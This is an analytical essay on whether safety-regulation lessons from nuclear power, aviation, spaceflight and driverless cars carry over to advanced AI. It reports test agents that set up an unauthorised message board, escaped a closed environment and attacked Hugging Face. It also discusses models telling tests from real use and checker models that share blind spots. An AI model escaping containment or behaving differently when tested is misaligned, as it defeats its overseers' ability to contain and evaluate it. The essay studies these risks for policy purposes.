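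Reactors have no comparable record. *Empires built on sand* (Downer and Ramana, 2020) examines Westinghouse's AP1000, the model built at Vogtle in Georgia. Westinghouse estimated that the reactor's core would melt once in 2.4 million years of operation. Even if all 415 of the world's nuclear plants were AP1000s, they would need almost 5,800 years to accumulate that much operating time. By contrast, airlines make about 37 million flights a year, so if the average flight lasts two hours, they accumulate a billion flight hours in less than 14 years.

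Engineers therefore have to work out a reactor's failure rate from tests of its parts and models of how the parts interact. Downer and Ramana point out that engineers who misunderstand a reactor will not only get its failure rate wrong but also build the same misunderstanding into it, whereas a bad weather forecast does not change the weather. The AP1000 reactor relies on gravity and natural air flow for emergency cooling, so it needs fewer pumps and less electricity, but its designers had less operating experience to draw on.

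Downer and Ramana show convincingly that nobody can know such a figure with confidence. The calculations still help rank dangers, as the Reactor Safety Study's finding about small leaks showed.

Devanney, a critic of American nuclear regulation, instead credits aviation's success to pass-or-fail tests on full-scale prototypes, under rules that the regulator does not change afterwards. Such tests catch common faults before passengers board, and reactor builders had too few tests of this kind. But the Comet and the 737 MAX both passed their certification tests. Prototype testing can explain why new airliners are fairly safe, but Downer's account better explains how they become safer after that.

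### Small trials and independent failures

Together with the history of the three industries, these arguments suggest eight conditions. The first is that small trials predict large failures. Aircraft mostly grew in small steps. A LessWrong *Book review* contrasts this with nuclear power. Twenty-five years after the first chain reaction, about eight American commercial plants were operating and 23 were under construction. It was as if manufacturers had gone straight from First World War aircraft to 100-seat airliners. Even LOFT, the reactor built to test emergency cooling, was far smaller than the plants it represented.

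AI developers can run large numbers of cheap tests, but the results do not carry over reliably even to very similar situations. Levy and Perl cite research in which leading language models switched between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time after small changes in wording. At those rates, a model that behaved well on 1,000 test prompts could respond differently to 50 to 200 of them if they were reworded.

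The second condition is that parts fail independently. In June 1982 volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 near Java, and the plane glided for several minutes before the crew restarted them. Downer argues in *When Failure is an Option* (2009) that calculations about spare equipment can mislead because parts can fail together.

AI systems have more causes of failure in common than engines do. Every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, and different companies train their models on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers.

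Shared blind spots matter because developers use one model to check another. Suppose a model does something harmful once in 10,000 tasks and the checking model misses 1% of harmful actions. If their mistakes are independent, a harmful action gets through once in a million tasks. If the checker shares the first model's blind spots and misses half of these cases, one gets through every 20,000 tasks on average.

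### Slow change and frequent warnings

AI clearly fails Downer's condition that designs change slowly. Boeing is still building versions of the 737 almost 60 years after its first flight, while OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.1 Astra within a few months in 2026.

But AI accumulates experience faster than any airline. If a billion people each have one conversation a day, a failure that occurs once in a billion conversations will happen about once a day. Developers could learn about very rare faults within weeks, if someone recognises and reports them. The next model may not have the same faults, however, so evidence about an AI model may lose much of its value within months, whereas a mechanic's knowledge of a 737 stays useful for decades.

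Minor incidents that warn of more serious ones are frequent in AI, which is encouraging. Developers learned what their models could do from the 2026 break-ins, in which nobody died. Aviation used such warnings in ETOPS, its scheme for twin-engine aircraft, by limiting the rate of engine shutdowns.

There are warnings about AI, but companies have not agreed on how to report the number of test runs behind them. Five break-ins in 10,000 runs would suggest a much worse problem than five in ten million. Perrow makes a related complaint that accident inquiries blame conditions found at the wrecked plant without checking how many safe plants had the same conditions. Regulators would also need a limit to compare the rate with, but Levy and Perl found that none of the main AI laws and frameworks they examined gives a number for acceptable risk.

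### Shared losses and control of access

Utilities accepted peer review because an accident at one nuclear plant hurt them all. That condition does not hold throughout aviation. A customer who distrusts one aircraft manufacturer can buy from another, whereas most electricity customers in 1979 could not switch suppliers. In 2019, the year regulators grounded the 737 MAX, Airbus delivered 863 aircraft and Boeing delivered 380.

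AI companies compete for customers as Boeing and Airbus do, so one company's embarrassment may help its rivals. A company can also lose business by being cautious. War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, reports that Anthropic lost its contract with the Department of Defense after refusing to drop its concerns about autonomous weapons and surveillance. The department then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and courts found the label unlawful. A disaster large enough to turn the public against AI would hurt every developer, but the smaller incidents so far have not created the shared interest that utilities had after Three Mile Island.

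Regulation also depends on someone controlling access. The Atomic Energy Commission could withhold a reactor's fuel, and a clearing house can refuse a risky member. An AI company has similar control while a model runs only on its own computers. Anthropic first shared Claude Mythos 5 with a limited group of trusted users so they could fix weaknesses in their software before others could exploit them.

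The company loses that control if it publishes the model's files or someone steals them. Several researchers therefore propose regulating the specialised chips needed to train advanced models, which are easier to control than software because they are physical objects from a few suppliers. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports that supporters of these proposals acknowledge that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that nothing in nuclear power corresponds to copying a finished model. Chip controls may slow the training of new models, but they do little to control a model already in circulation.

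### Staying put and behaving normally in tests

The containment building at Three Mile Island stayed intact although half the core had melted. Molten fuel can break through a wall, but the building's designers did not have to plan for a hazard that would deliberately try to escape.

War on the Rocks describes an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents inside a closed computing environment. The agents used an internal file store to set up an unauthorised message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided into teams. They then exploited a weakness to reach the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information for their task.

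The task concerned software security, and its designers had thought it impossible. Nobody had told the agents to break out. Their behaviour makes it hard to apply the reasoning behind reactor containment to AI. Engineers can estimate the pressure from a given amount of steam and build a wall to hold it, but a capable model may find a weakness that the designers of its containment overlooked, and a more capable model may find more. The agents were already using the message board before they got out, which was also a warning.

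The last condition is that a system does not change its behaviour because someone is testing it. The Comet cabin in the water tank would have cracked whether or not engineers were watching. People may act differently when they are being judged, which is why INPO's president worried about judging plants by their shutdowns.

Language models can often tell tests from real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) reports a trial in which models were shown 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model would correctly pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human judges. A model that recognises a test may not cheat on it, but a developer can no longer assume that good behaviour in testing will continue afterwards, and more tests of the same kind would not show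 whether it does. Nobody testing the hardware of aircraft and reactors had to consider this problem.

### Rockets and driverless cars

Two other technologies help show which of these conditions matter most. In 2004, as private companies were starting to build spacecraft for tourists, Congress barred the FAA for eight years from regulating the safety of people on board, except in response to a death, a serious injury or a dangerous close call. The FAA still protects people on the ground, and companies must tell passengers in writing that the government has not certified the spacecraft as safe. Congress has extended the ban several times, and the 2024 extension runs until 1 January 2028.

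This is close to what Wildavsky recommended, and most of the risk falls on people who have agreed to it. But there have been too few flights to learn much from. In October 2014 Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up over California, killing the co-pilot, who had unlocked its braking system too early. The NTSB faulted the builder for not guarding against that single mistake. Congress extended the ban the following year.

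A good record would not prove much either. If one flight in 20 were fatal, a company would still have about a 5% chance of completing 60 flights without a death. The argument for waiting for more experience is weak when experience accumulates this slowly. The first American aviation rules relied on basic engineering standards instead of a long accident record.

Driverless cars have an advantage because they drive enormous distances and have minor crashes often enough to count. California issues permits in steps, first for testing with a human driver, then for testing without one, and then for public use. Companies need a separate permit to carry paying passengers. The state can also move a company back to an earlier step. In October 2023, a vehicle in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet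 while pulling over. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later and said the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars.

Waymo, Cruise's main rival, kept operating and began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. According to Fortune, several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide but continued on city streets.

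According to the same Fortune report, Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. This is strong evidence about injuries but weaker evidence about deaths, because at the American rate of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only about three over that distance. The freeway incidents also show that the cars can share a weakness despite a good average, since the same software drives all of them.

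The table gives a rough judgment of how far each technology meets the conditions.

| Condition | Commercial human spaceflight | Driverless cars | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small trials predict large failures | Partly | Mostly | Weakly |
| Parts fail independently | Partly | No, cars share software | No, copies share a model |
| Designs change slowly | Partly | No | No |
| Minor precursors are frequent | No, too few flights | Yes, with mileage to compare | Yes, without a common count |
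| One firm's failure hurts all | Probably | Partly | Partly |
| Someone controls access | Yes, by launch licence | Yes, by state permit | Only while the developer holds the files |
| The hazard stays where it is put | Mostly | Yes | No |
| The system does not respond to being tested | Yes | Yes, as far as anyone knows | No |

Driverless cars do not meet two of the eight conditions, yet staged approval has worked fairly well for them. California could see the failures, compare them with miles driven and withdraw permission to use freeways without stopping the whole service. Spaceflight regulators have the power to refuse a launch but few failures to learn from. AI has plenty of minor failures, and developers could publish the figures needed to calculate failure rates. Limits based on those rates would work best for models that the developer can still withdraw.

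### Is the nuclear comparison any use?

Some critics think comparing AI with nuclear technology is a mistake. The War on the Rocks article accepts one parallel: an American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide alone to release a dangerous model. But voters elect the president and Congress can impeach him or her, while AI executives answer mainly to investors.

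The article's stronger objection is that governments guard nuclear weapons closely, while AI companies make money by giving as many people as possible access to their models. Two experts quoted there argue that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog" to the public release of such a powerful general tool.

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She lists similar criticisms, including that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies dominate it, and that experts disagree about its dangers. She notes that magazines including *Foreign Affairs* have published strong criticism of the idea of an International Atomic Energy Agency for AI. But she concludes that comparisons can be useful even when the technologies differ greatly, because researchers are often looking for something other than an institution to copy.

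Some writers use ideas from nuclear history to analyse AI. One proposal adapts nuclear deterrence, suggesting that rival powers could each threaten to sabotage the other's attempt to dominate with superintelligent AI. Other writers look for warnings. Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies got into the wartime atomic bomb project, and argued that AI developers should not postpone safety research in the hope that secrecy will give them time for it later. A third group cites the 1940s plans for international control of atomic energy to show that governments have seriously considered plans this bold before.

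Hatz is right that differences can be informative, but her method probably makes the comparison look more useful than it is. She included only works that set out to draw lessons from the nuclear field and made recommendations for AI, so work by people who think the comparison is worthless would rarely qualify. Her review also shows how researchers use the analogy, not whether the resulting policies work, and almost nobody has tried those policies yet.

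The critics and Hatz also often discuss different things. The War on the Rocks objections concern weapons, which governments own and hope never to use. Power reactors are a closer match for commercial AI because private American companies have owned them since the 1950s, sold their output to the public, and pressed regulators to move faster. Hatz found that the works on domestic safety rules, which draw on nuclear power and aviation, were fairly optimistic about adapting existing methods. That optimism is reasonable for incident reporting and outside inspection, but harder to justify for containment and pre-release testing, because AI does not meet the conditions that made those methods work.

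In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich writes that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons involved disagreement about the line between peaceful and dangerous uses of nuclear technology. She therefore questions another supposed difference between nuclear technology and AI, that this line is clear for nuclear technology but doesn't exist for AI. Governments settled where the line was through years of technical work and bargaining, and they adopted the safeguards that enough of them would accept, which were not always the most reliable available.
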